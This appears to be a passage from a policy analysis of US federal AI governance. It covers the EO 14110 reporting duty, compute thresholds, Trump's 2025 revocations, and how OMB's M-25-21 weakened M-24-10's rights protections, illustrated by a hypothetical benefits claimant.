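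Mehra also weakens the case against the order by quoting the wrong parts of it. Mehra objects that the reporting duty rests on vague concerns about discrimination, labeling AI content and displaced workers, but the passages quoted come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principles. Section 4.2 has its own stated purpose, "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. None of the test topics listed in Section 4.2 concerns bias.

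Mehra's legal test is more useful. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton had based on a purchasing law. The court required a clear connection between the order and the law's purposes, even if the order led to a good outcome. The same test applied to Biden's order would favor questions about model security over open-ended ones about safety, and would make BIS's fourth topic hard to defend. Buchanan's remark about making AI safe for the public would not have helped the government.

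Mehra also suggests that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Applying it to a reporting duty on at most 15 companies seems hard to justify. Mehra concedes that courts have traditionally used the doctrine against agency regulations and that no specific cost figures were readily available.

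The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mehra thinks Trump could lawfully order AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, as long as the order named specific foreign threats and tied its demands to real defense needs. The brief also suggests requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks, which is a heavier burden than filing a report. Under Mehra's reading, a president could probably get most of the information in section 4.2 with a more carefully drafted order. No court ruled on Biden's version before Trump revoked it.

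### Compute as a measure of danger

The other main objection, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker made in 2024, is that the amount of arithmetic used to train a model is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, quotes Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

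Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a given ability takes less compute each year, and increasingly capable models fall below a fixed reporting threshold. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would perform like one trained at the threshold of 10²⁶.

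BIS tried to address part of this by defining training to include fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They say that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute, so including it changes the total very little, and that downstream developers may fine-tune the same model many times. Their point about measurement is sound, but it also shows that compute can be a poor guide to what a model gains from fine-tuning.

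A model can also do more computation when it answers a question, for instance by working through a problem at length or trying many solutions and keeping the best. This can make it more capable without additional training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing compute thresholds do not count this kind of computation. Biden's cluster test would have helped a little, because a company had to report a large cluster even if it used the cluster mostly to run finished models. But the report would have given only the cluster's size and location, not what the models could do.

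Some dangerous uses need little compute from the start. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives the example of an attacker using a small model to design a deadly pathogen. The separate threshold for biological models partly addressed this risk, but it would not have covered a small general-purpose model. The paper accepts that compute limits can still hinder attacks that need a lot of compute, such as large-scale harmful campaigns.

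Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They call compute "only a crude proxy" for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for its risks. They still defend it as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before a model exists, a cloud provider can check it, and a company that cuts it to avoid the rules usually gets a weaker model. Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk more directly, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should determine which companies the government looks at, and tests should help determine what safeguards those companies need.

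*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the governor's request, reached a similar conclusion. It recommended against using training compute alone, partly because compute does not show how widely people will use a model. Researchers have not reached a consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) identifies three camps: those who support compute thresholds if governments use them well, those who want to avoid them, and those who would combine them with other measures.

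Hooker's criticism matters less for a reporting duty than for a ban or a license. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold lost some time on paperwork. If the threshold missed a dangerous model, the government knew no less than it would have without the rule, unless officials assumed that unreported models were safe. The European Union's AI Act attaches more demanding duties to a threshold ten times lower, including risk assessments and incident reports, so mistakes there burden companies more.

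Biden also told the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, which answers the complaint that they were fixed forever, but he did not say whether to raise or lower them. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient training is a reason to lower the thresholds, while falling prices are a reason to raise them so that the burden on smaller companies does not grow. A future Secretary would have had to choose between higher thresholds that missed capable models and lower ones that brought in hundreds of reports.

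### The burden on open models

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fit the reporting duty badly. A developer can describe how it protects weights during training, but that information is of little use once it has published them. A developer that gives its model away also has no sales from it to pay for compliance. BIS also defined "company" to include universities, research centers and any other organized group, so a nonprofit project would have had the same duties as Google.

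In practice, the threshold exempted nearly all open-model developers and universities from reporting. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, an open model from one of the world's richest companies, used less than 40 percent of the compute that would have triggered a report. A university would have needed a budget far beyond normal academic funding to reach the threshold. Section 4.2 also did not prohibit developers from publishing weights, whatever their tests had found.

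People who adapt open models had more reason to worry, because the proposed rule was vague. It covered any "training run" above 10²⁶ operations and counted fine-tuning as training. If BIS counted each run separately, a startup fine-tuning someone else's model would almost never come close to the threshold, but if BIS added the fine-tuning to the original developer's total, the startup could owe quarterly reports on a model it had barely changed. The wording, "conducting any AI model training run", favors the first reading, but CCIA was right to complain that the definition was unclear, and BIS could have fixed it with one sentence.

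Arguably, the duty also required too little of companies that release open models. If a company discovers that a model it runs on its own servers helps with cyberattacks, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can no longer do so once it has published the weights. Yet the threshold was the same for both kinds of model, and the order set no deadline for reporting test results before release. Under BIS's quarterly schedule, a company could have published a model's weights before its answers about that model were due.

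## What the 2025 orders revoked and what they could not

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, which ended AI developers' duty to report to the government. OMB's rules for federal agencies, which the order had also called for, stayed in force for another 73 days, until OMB replaced them. Congress had required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, but had never required anyone to collect reports from developers.

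### One entry in a list of 78

Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda by name in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Executive Order 14110 is the 59th entry. The list opens with Executive Order 13985, the racial equity order Biden signed on his first day in 2021, and includes Executive Order 14091, the 2023 equity order. As Friedler and Selbst point out, M-24-10 took its definition of algorithmic discrimination from the 2023 order, so agencies were now following a memorandum that relied on a revoked order for one of its main terms.

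Trump gave one set of reasons for the whole list. He wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion programs had replaced merit with "a divisive and dangerous preferential hierarchy", and also blamed Biden's border and climate policies. He did not mention AI outside the list.

Trump told agencies to stop carrying out "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" immediately. Two White House advisers were to review all government actions taken under the 78 documents and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". The national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI therefore came under review but stayed in force for the time being.

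The order canceled only what it named. It left out an order on building AI infrastructure that Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. Trump did not revoke that order until July 23, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for its chapter on AI.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 had also amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, the White House reported the revocation of Executive Order 14110 and confirmed that the emergency "remains in effect". The emergency powers behind Biden's planned rule on foreign customers of cloud companies therefore remained in force after the revocation.

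### The review of what agencies had done

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review actions taken under Biden's order for conflicts with the new policy.

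The advisers for science and technology, AI and crypto, and national security had to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110, and identify any that were or might be inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, agencies were to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime.

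The instruction on exemptions could weaken M-24-10 even before OMB revised it. Agencies could no longer request extensions, but a chief AI officer could still waive a safeguard with a written justification. An officer who had hesitated to do this under Biden now had a presidential instruction to use every available exemption.

Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on purchasing, M-24-18, "as necessary" to fit the new policy. He did not tell OMB to withdraw them. OMB issued replacements for both on April 3, after the March 24 deadline.

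Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's AI order, as the notes in the U.S. Code and the White House's own letter to Congress both record, but Trump has been inconsistent about this. He wrote in Executive Order 14179 that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but it has no revoking clause and refers to Biden's order as already revoked. In December 2025 he again credited Executive Order 14179 with the revocation, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

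### The arguments over revocation

The administration made an ideological argument and an economic one. In Executive Order 14179, Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a second round of revocations in March said such steps were necessary to "end radical ideology". On the economy, Trump called Biden's policies "barriers to American AI innovation" in January and an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in December.

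Others made more specific complaints. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned about competitiveness, and Mehra objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. Neither claimed that the whole order was harmful.

"Paralyze" is a poor description of what Biden's order did. Most of its instructions went to the government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counts over 100 requirements for federal agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The reporting duty did bind private companies, but only a few of the largest, and it did not require them to get permission for anything. A more persuasive economic case against the order would have been that the number of models above the threshold was likely to grow quickly, and that a later president might turn the duty to report into a duty to seek approval. Trump did not make that case in either of the January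 orders.

The ideological argument fits some parts of Biden's order much better than others. The sections on civil rights pursued a social goal, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the government should pursue it through AI policy. But testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has nothing to do with diversity programs. Trump gave no separate reason for ending the reports on such tests. The Congressional Research Service later noted that some tasks in his 2026 order on frontier models resemble tasks in the order he had revoked.

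Friedler and Selbst object most to the retreat on discrimination. They see the administration as generally hostile to concerns about equity, and they connect its AI policy to Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, in which Trump wrote that disparate impact "violates our Constitution". Disparate impact is the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if no one intended it to be. Friedler and Selbst call Trump's position "obviously not a correct statement of the law as it stands today". They also argue that, for algorithms, the theory matters more than rules against intentional discrimination.

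The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights describes a hiring tool that learned from old data to mark down women's résumés, which can happen without anyone intending it. An agency that looks only for intentional discrimination would probably clear such a tool.

### What happened to each instrument

The policies in force or in use on January 19, 2025, fall into four groups.

| Fate | Instrument | Reason |
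|---|---|---|
| Ended at once | Reporting duty for developers | Only Executive Order 14110 required it |
| Ended at once | Equity orders 13985 and 14091 | Trump revoked them by name |
| Left standing until replaced | M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Trump told OMB to revise them |
| Left standing until replaced | Agencies' civil rights guidance on AI | Each agency controls its own guidance |
| Already completed | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | It had no legal force to remove |
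| Already completed | Companies' answers to the 2024 survey | The government already had them |
| Required by statute | An OMB memorandum on agency AI | AI in Government Act of 2020 |
| Required by statute | AI use case inventories | Advancing American AI Act of 2022 |
| Required by statute | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 |

The revocation left BIS with a proposed rule on quarterly reports but no presidential order to support it. BIS could still survey defense suppliers, but nobody was telling it to survey AI laboratories. The government kept the information companies had sent in 2024, though that information was going out of date.

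The orders' effect on civil rights guidance is harder to determine because agencies issued it on different grounds. Guidance that an agency wrote to comply with Biden's 2023 order fell under the review in Executive Order 14179. Guidance from before October 2023 did not, but the broader review in Executive Order 14148 could cover it if the agency had acted under one of the equity orders. In either case, the guidance remained in place until the agency withdrew it, which an agency can generally do without the public comment period required for a rule.

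Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the law that the guidance explains. A lender that refuses credit on an algorithm's advice must still give its reasons, whether or not a regulator publishes guidance on how to do so. Similarly, Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so Trump could tell agencies to enforce it less but could not abolish it. Reduced enforcement still hurts applicants who cannot afford a lawyer and were relying on an agency to bring the case.

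The Blueprint was not binding, so Trump did not need to revoke it, and he did not list it in Executive Order 14148. The sentences OMB had copied from the Blueprint into M-24-10 would survive only if OMB chose to keep them.

NIST had published its risk framework nine months before Biden's order. Congress required NIST to develop the framework and periodically update it, and GAO lists that duty among the requirements still current in July 2025. Congress also required the framework to define aspects of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy, fairness and bias. NIST can rewrite those definitions, but it would struggle to justify leaving bias out. But Congress made the framework voluntary, so it protects people only where an organization decides to use it.

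### The order and two statutes underneath

OMB opened M-24-10 by citing three authorities: Biden's Executive Order 14110, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act. Revoking the order removed only the first. The two statutes appear as notes in the U.S. Code title *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. Agencies also remained subject to Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), which Trump had signed near the end of his first term and which neither he nor Biden revoked.

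| Source | What OMB must do | What agencies must do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 | Set out and issue common guidance | Follow nine principles; publish a yearly inventory; fix or retire AI that conflicts with the order | When a president revokes it |
| AI in Government Act | Issue a memorandum and update it every two years | Publish a plan to follow it, or state that they do not use AI or expect to | 2037, by GAO's count |
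| Advancing American AI Act | Consider the 2020 principles; require inventories; review contract terms | Keep an inventory of current and planned uses and publish what they can | Contract terms in December 2027, inventories in early 2028 |

Trump's 2020 order contains early versions of several safeguards that people associate with Biden. Agencies must respect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, test their AI regularly, and be able to switch it off if it behaves inconsistently with its purpose. They should look for uses of AI whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", arguably a stricter standard than M-24-10's "meaningfully outweigh". Agencies also had 120 days after completing an inventory to plan how to fix or retire any AI that conflicted with the order. M-24-10 was firmer because it required agencies to comply or stop using the AI, while in 2020 Trump asked them only to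 "strive" to carry out their plans, as far as their resources allowed.

Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month. The act requires OMB to issue a memorandum that informs agencies' policies on buying and using AI and recommends ways to remove barriers to AI while protecting civil rights and civil liberties. The memorandum must also identify best practices for finding and reducing "any discriminatory impact or bias" against groups that federal law protects. This last requirement is in tension with Executive Order 14281, in which Trump told agencies to give discriminatory impact less priority.

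The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required OMB to consider the 2020 order's principles when writing the memorandum. If a future president revoked the order, OMB would arguably still have to consider them, because Congress referred to them in the statute. OMB must also consider the views of civil rights and privacy experts from outside the government. The act singled out the Department of Homeland Security, whose own AI policies must give "full consideration" to effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. This requirement applies to tools such as the Hurricane Score and the border towers regardless of OMB's guidance.

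These laws have large gaps. The 2022 act exempts the intelligence agencies entirely and exempts the Defense Department from its inventory requirement. Neither statute covers private employers or states, such as a state that uses an algorithm to cut someone's home care.

The statutes require much less than M-24-10 did. Congress told OMB to "inform", "recommend" and "identify", but it did not tell agencies to assess each consequential system, notify the people it harms, offer them a human alternative, or stop using AI that fails the tests. Those requirements came from Biden's order and OMB's own choices in writing M-24-10. OMB could therefore drop many of them and still comply with the statutes, as long as it issued a memorandum covering the subjects Congress had listed.

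A statute can keep a duty in force through a change of president, but it doesn't ensure that agencies carry it out. OMB issued its first memorandum two and a half years after the September 2021 deadline. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out their AI requirements. By July 2025, three of those agencies had implemented four recommendations in total, and the other 16 had implemented none.

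### Permission and obligation

The reporting duty also rested on a statute, the Defense Production Act. But that act does not mention AI, and it allows a president to require reports "in his discretion". Biden was therefore able to impose the duty, and Trump to end it, without Congress, and nobody could argue in court that Trump had to keep requiring reports. Under the AI in Government Act, by contrast, OMB "shall issue" a memorandum and "shall issue updates", whoever is president.

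In July 2025, GAO found 15 government-wide AI requirements for OMB, nine of which came from statutes. It found ten such requirements for the Commerce Department. All ten came from statutes, and none involves collecting reports from AI developers.

Timing explains part of this. Congress passed one of the OMB statutes two years before ChatGPT's release and the other less than a month after it. Government use of AI was already a familiar subject at the time, but few members had considered regulating the training of very large models. When Biden issued his order ten months after the second statute, he could build on existing law for agencies but had to adapt a law from the Korean War to cover developers.

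If legal form decides which policies survive, we would expect OMB to have replaced M-24-10 rather than leave agencies with no memorandum, and the inventories to have continued. We would expect safeguards that Congress never asked for, such as opt-outs and individual notice, to have been much easier to lose. We would also expect the reporting duty to have disappeared until a president or Congress restored it. A president could do that quickly, since the Defense Production Act still offers the same disputed authority that Biden used.

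The legal grounds OMB cited after the revocation fit this prediction. OMB tied M-25-21, its 2025 replacement, to the same two statutes and Executive Order 13960, but cited Trump's Executive Order 14179 in place of Biden's order. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) based the next inventories on Executive Order 13960, M-25-21 and the 2022 statute.

But the law may not be the whole explanation. Friedler and Selbst argue that agencies need a document of this kind to function, because officials cannot tell from broad principles what to do about a particular system. Some of the same people also stayed involved. Lynne Parker, for example, worked on AI policy in the White House under Trump, Biden and then Trump again. Both factors could have preserved much of M-24-10 without any statute. OMB's long delay before 2024 gives Friedler and Selbst's view some support,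 since it shows that a legal duty alone was not enough to produce a memorandum. The statutes better explain why OMB could not withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it, while the document's usefulness and experienced staff may explain why OMB kept so much that Congress had not required.

Congress required the inventories for only five years. Unless it renews the requirement, from early 2028 they will depend on Trump's 2020 order and whatever OMB memorandum is in force. A president could then end them without Congress's approval, as Trump ended the reporting duty.

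## What became of the rights protections

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) kept more of Biden's rights policy than Trump's January 2025 orders might have suggested. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced its memo M-24-10 with M-25-21, which still required agencies to apply minimum practices to consequential uses of AI or end those uses. But OMB dropped three protections for individuals: notice that AI had led to a decision against them, the option of a human alternative, and tests for unequal results across demographic groups.

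The new memorandum is about a third shorter. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". A month earlier, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) had asked OMB to keep M-24-10's requirements for plain-language entries in the public inventories and for notice to "negatively affected individuals". OMB kept the inventories, which Congress required anyway, and dropped the individual notice.

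### The two memoranda side by side

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Presumed cases | Two lists of 14 purposes, for AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | One list of 15, for AI that "serves as a principal basis" for the decision |
| Taking a use off the list | The chief AI officer decides after a written risk assessment and tells OMB within 30 days | Another official can decide, and notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
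| Testing | Realistic conditions; no use of the AI if tests fail to show benefits and controlled risks | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, with a plan to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Benefits should meaningfully outweigh risks | No such balancing test; adds costs, savings and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Monitoring | Human review and new tests at least once a year | Tests and periodic human review "where feasible" |
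| Appeals | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Notice | Public inventory, notice to people who deal with the system, and notice of adverse decisions | Public inventory |
| Opt-out | Human alternative where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
| Discrimination | Compare groups and reduce harmful gaps | Look for violations of civil rights law; describe plans to reduce "unlawful discrimination" |
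| Non-compliant use | Stop by December 1, 2024, without an extension or waiver | Stop by April 3, 2026, without a waiver |

M-25-21 considerably weakens the list of presumed cases. Under M-24-10, a listed use could count even if the AI only influenced the outcome, but under M-25-21 it counts only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The definition of high-impact AI already requires this, so the list adds little, and an official who thinks the AI is not a principal basis can leave the use out. However, OMB wrote that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an employee's sign-off should not be enough to exempt a system.

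OMB also removed voting infrastructure, emotion detection and a long entry on education from the list of presumed cases. Using AI to decide who gets student aid may still be covered, because the definition includes access to education. The list no longer names gunshot detection, but "detection of weapons or violent activity" probably covers it.

The test for a waiver is nearly word for word the one in M-24-10, although National Law Review lists waivers among the key differences. The new provision is an exemption for pilot programs. A pilot can skip the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The exemption could matter a great deal, because Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60 percent of the uses whose stage is known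 were pilots or not yet deployed.

A new requirement that an official sign the impact assessment and accept the risk could make agencies more careful, because a failed system can be traced to the person who signed. But OMB wants agencies to assign this to officials at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably those responsible for what the system is meant to achieve. These officials may be too willing to sign if their programs depend on the system.

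OMB issued M-25-22, on buying AI, the same day. It replaced M-24-18 but kept the main link between contracts and safeguards. Friedler and Selbst quote the memo's instruction that contracts "must ensure compliance" with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. An agency can therefore still require test data by contract instead of relying on the vendor to volunteer it. In both 2025 memoranda, OMB also tells agencies to prefer American AI.

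### One claimant under both memoranda

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits uses a machine learning model to flag people who may no longer qualify. A caseworker reviews each file but usually agrees with the model. The model flags a woman with a chronic illness who still qualifies, and the caseworker ends her benefits.

The model should fall under both memoranda. It affects access to a critical government service, and M-25-21 lists decisions about "continued eligibility for ongoing benefits" among the uses it presumes are covered. Under either memorandum, the agency should have tested the model before launch, assessed its effects, had someone outside the development team review that assessment, and trained the caseworker. But an official working under M-25-21 can more easily avoid these requirements by arguing that the caseworker's judgment is the principal basis for the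 decision and the model only suggests which files to open.

Suppose also that the model wrongly flags 4 percent of eligible white claimants and 8 percent of eligible Black claimants. M-24-10 required the agency to look for such a gap and reduce it if it led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. Under M-25-21, the agency has to monitor the model for adverse effects, including violations of civil rights law, but it does not have to calculate the two error rates separately. It could report an overall error rate of 5 or 6 percent without finding the gap.

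The woman would get a letter under either memorandum, because other laws generally require an agency to tell people that it is ending a benefit and why. M-24-10 also required the agency to tell her that its use of AI had led to the decision, and how to contact someone about it. Under M-25-21, the agency can cite her medical records in the letter without mentioning the model.

She can still appeal. M-25-21 is broader than M-24-10 on appeals, because it extends human review to people affected by any high-impact use, including those that mainly concern safety. But she is less likely to win if she doesn't know that a model was used. If the reviewer sees only the caseworker's conclusion, he may repeat the mistake. Her lawyer could search the agency's public inventory, but would first have to suspect that the agency used AI. In the Blueprint's Medicaid example, the client's lawyer did not suspect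 this until a court hearing.

The woman also loses the chance to ask for a human decision from the start. She might have had that chance under M-24-10, where practicable, though an agency could refuse if it used the model solely to detect fraud. If the agency cannot bring the model into compliance, it must still stop using it. That duty protects future claimants, but she could not sue to enforce it under either memorandum.

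### How much continuity there was

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the memoranda more notable than the differences. OMB kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the inventories, the minimum practices and the duty to stop. It also left agencies to judge most risks for themselves.

They identify two main changes. The first is a turn to general risk management. OMB merged rights and safety into a single category, much as the European Union's AI Act puts both under "high-risk" AI, and removed individuals' notice and opt-out protections. The second is a retreat from equity. The words "equity" and "bias" do not appear in the new memorandum.

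Friedler and Selbst's explanations are that agencies need such a document to function and that some of the people stayed. They name Lynne Parker and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and was chief technology officer in Trump's first term. They add that writing the original memorandum and taking public comments on it was a lot of work, which officials would not have wanted to repeat.

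Friedler and Selbst are cautious about reading much into individual cuts, since OMB was plainly trying to use fewer words. For instance, M-24-10 required agencies to monitor AI generally, and its part on rights-impacting AI also required them to monitor for discrimination. Once OMB had merged the categories, an editor might have deleted the second requirement as a repetition. But Friedler and Selbst think it more likely that OMB weakened the protections intentionally, because it removed "equity" and "bias" and the administration was generally hostile to these concerns.

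In its list of risks in M-24-10, OMB warned of outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". In the M-25-21 list, it changed this to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new wording leaves out discriminatory effects and is no shorter, so saving words cannot explain the change.

The case for continuity is strong for general safeguards and much weaker for rights protections. M-24-10 required nine practices for all consequential AI. Eight survive in some form, but public notice is no longer required. M-24-10 also required six practices for rights-impacting AI alone, and only human review survives at close to full strength. OMB reduced consultation with affected communities to an option for users and the public to send feedback, limited monitoring for discrimination to violations of the law, and removed the other three practices.

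Brookings also saw continuity in the 2025 memoranda, while the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found similar elements in a "more flexible, agency-driven model". Flexibility helps an agency with unusual systems, but it also makes protection depend more on who runs the agency. Friedler and Selbst share this worry, noting that agencies must now implement "appropriate mitigations", a phrase so vague that officials could do very little and still say they have complied.

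### What counts as unlawful discrimination

M-25-21 still directs agencies to protect civil rights, a subject Congress requires OMB to address. How much this instruction protects people depends on what the government considers a violation. Twenty days after OMB issued the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejected disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent.

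Suppose a federal agency used a hiring tool that marked down women's résumés, like the one in the Blueprint. An official who accepts disparate impact would compare the pass rates of men and women, then ask whether the tool measures anything the job requires. If the official followed the order instead, he would look only for intent to discriminate, find none, and could conclude that M-25-21 does not require him to fix the tool.

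Courts can still apply employment law, which covers effects, but the agency first decides what its own monitoring should look for. Friedler and Selbst therefore think the order makes the narrower memorandum worse. An algorithm has no intentions, and its builders usually don't intend to discriminate, so a search for intent will miss most of the ways it can treat groups unequally.

In the benefits case, the memorandum's wording may matter more than the order. The Constitution forbids only intentional racial discrimination by the government, as the Supreme Court held in 1976, and the main civil rights law on federal funding covers organizations that receive the money, not federal agencies. So the claimants whom the model wrongly flagged at twice the usual rate might have had no legal claim of racial discrimination even under Biden. M-24-10 helped them because it also covered "harmful bias" that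 no law prohibited, whereas M-25-21 does not cover such bias.

The AI in Government Act requires OMB to identify best practices for reducing discriminatory impact, but M-25-21 has hardly any advice on how to do that. It is reasonable to defend the new approach on the grounds that OMB should hold agencies to the law and leave it to Congress to go further, but Congress did go a little further when it included this requirement in the Act.

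### What agencies have done since

Agencies had to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by the end of September 2025. FedScoop found roughly 20 plans and 14 AI strategies from 22 agencies. The next AI use inventories were due in December, but a 43-day government shutdown delayed them until January 28, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

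The combined list had 3,611 uses, up from 2,133 the year before. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a much larger increase, 105 percent, because it starts from the incomplete first list for 2024. Some of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact, up from 351 labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, but the share of uses with these labels fell from 16 percent to 12 percent. NASA, which has only one high-impact use, accounts for part of the fall, but without NASA the share would still have dropped to about 14 percent.

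To see whether agencies were relabeling systems, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the two years. Of the matched uses that had been rights- or safety-impacting, 175 (about 85 percent) became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice (DOJ). Eight uses that had not been rights- or safety-impacting became high-impact, including some in medical diagnosis and billing. The 85 percent figure is good evidence of continuity, but it excludes systems that could not be matched.

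For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had decided were not high-impact, although OMB presumes they are. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow". Friedler said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. She is right, but her criticism also applies to Biden's memorandum, which she contributed to and which had the same words in its definition. OMB kept those words in 2025 but changed the looser test for the presumed cases, which had partly made up for the strict definition.

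The test leaves wide room for interpretation. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Yet OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes "pre-employment screening" and hiring. The advice can be consistent with the list if a human weighs each application. It is much harder to defend if a manager reads only the twenty résumés that the software ranked highest, because the software has then rejected everyone else.

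Agencies had to bring their high-impact uses into compliance by April 3, 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported in *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* that six had done so, including the Labor Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the State Department. Others reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* listed the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice among those lagging. These two departments run many of the systems that can do people the most harm, such as tools for policing and detention.

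Under Biden, M-24-10 let agencies ask OMB for an extra year to comply. M-25-21 has no extensions, so an agency that had not brought a system into compliance by April 3 should have stopped using it, unless it had a waiver or the system was an exempt pilot.

The published inventories do not show much of this work. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about how agencies were handling risks. Several agencies added detail around the April deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, posted new files in April and May (EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026)). A blank entry does not prove that an agency skipped a test, but Friedler told FedScoop that even the VA, whose 2024 entries were unusually candid, had published less about its risks in 2025, which gave her less confidence in the people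 running its systems.

Criticism of DHS continued into the autumn. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) charge in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. The AI inventories also leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, introduced at agencies.

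Staff cuts threaten human oversight, one of the protections that OMB kept. In October 2026, an information technology official at the Agriculture Department said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight and appeals both need employees with enough time to review a model's output and disagree with it. If the caseworker in the benefits example had to clear twice as many files, she would probably agree with the model even more often.

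Outsiders have little to rely on besides agencies' own accounts. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier, but it came out too early to audit compliance with M-25-21. Waivers are also hard to track, because OMB has agencies report them separately from the inventory of individual uses. An auditor could learn more by choosing 20 high-impact systems and asking to see the tests for each.

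### A different idea of bias

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, large language models that agencies buy must be truthful when people ask for facts, and developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the models' answers. Trump gave diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of such an ideology, and complained that an image generator had changed the race or sex of historical figures.

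That complaint had some basis. In early 2024 Google paused its Gemini model's generation of pictures of people after it produced, among other things, racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. A government researcher who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers should get an accurate one.

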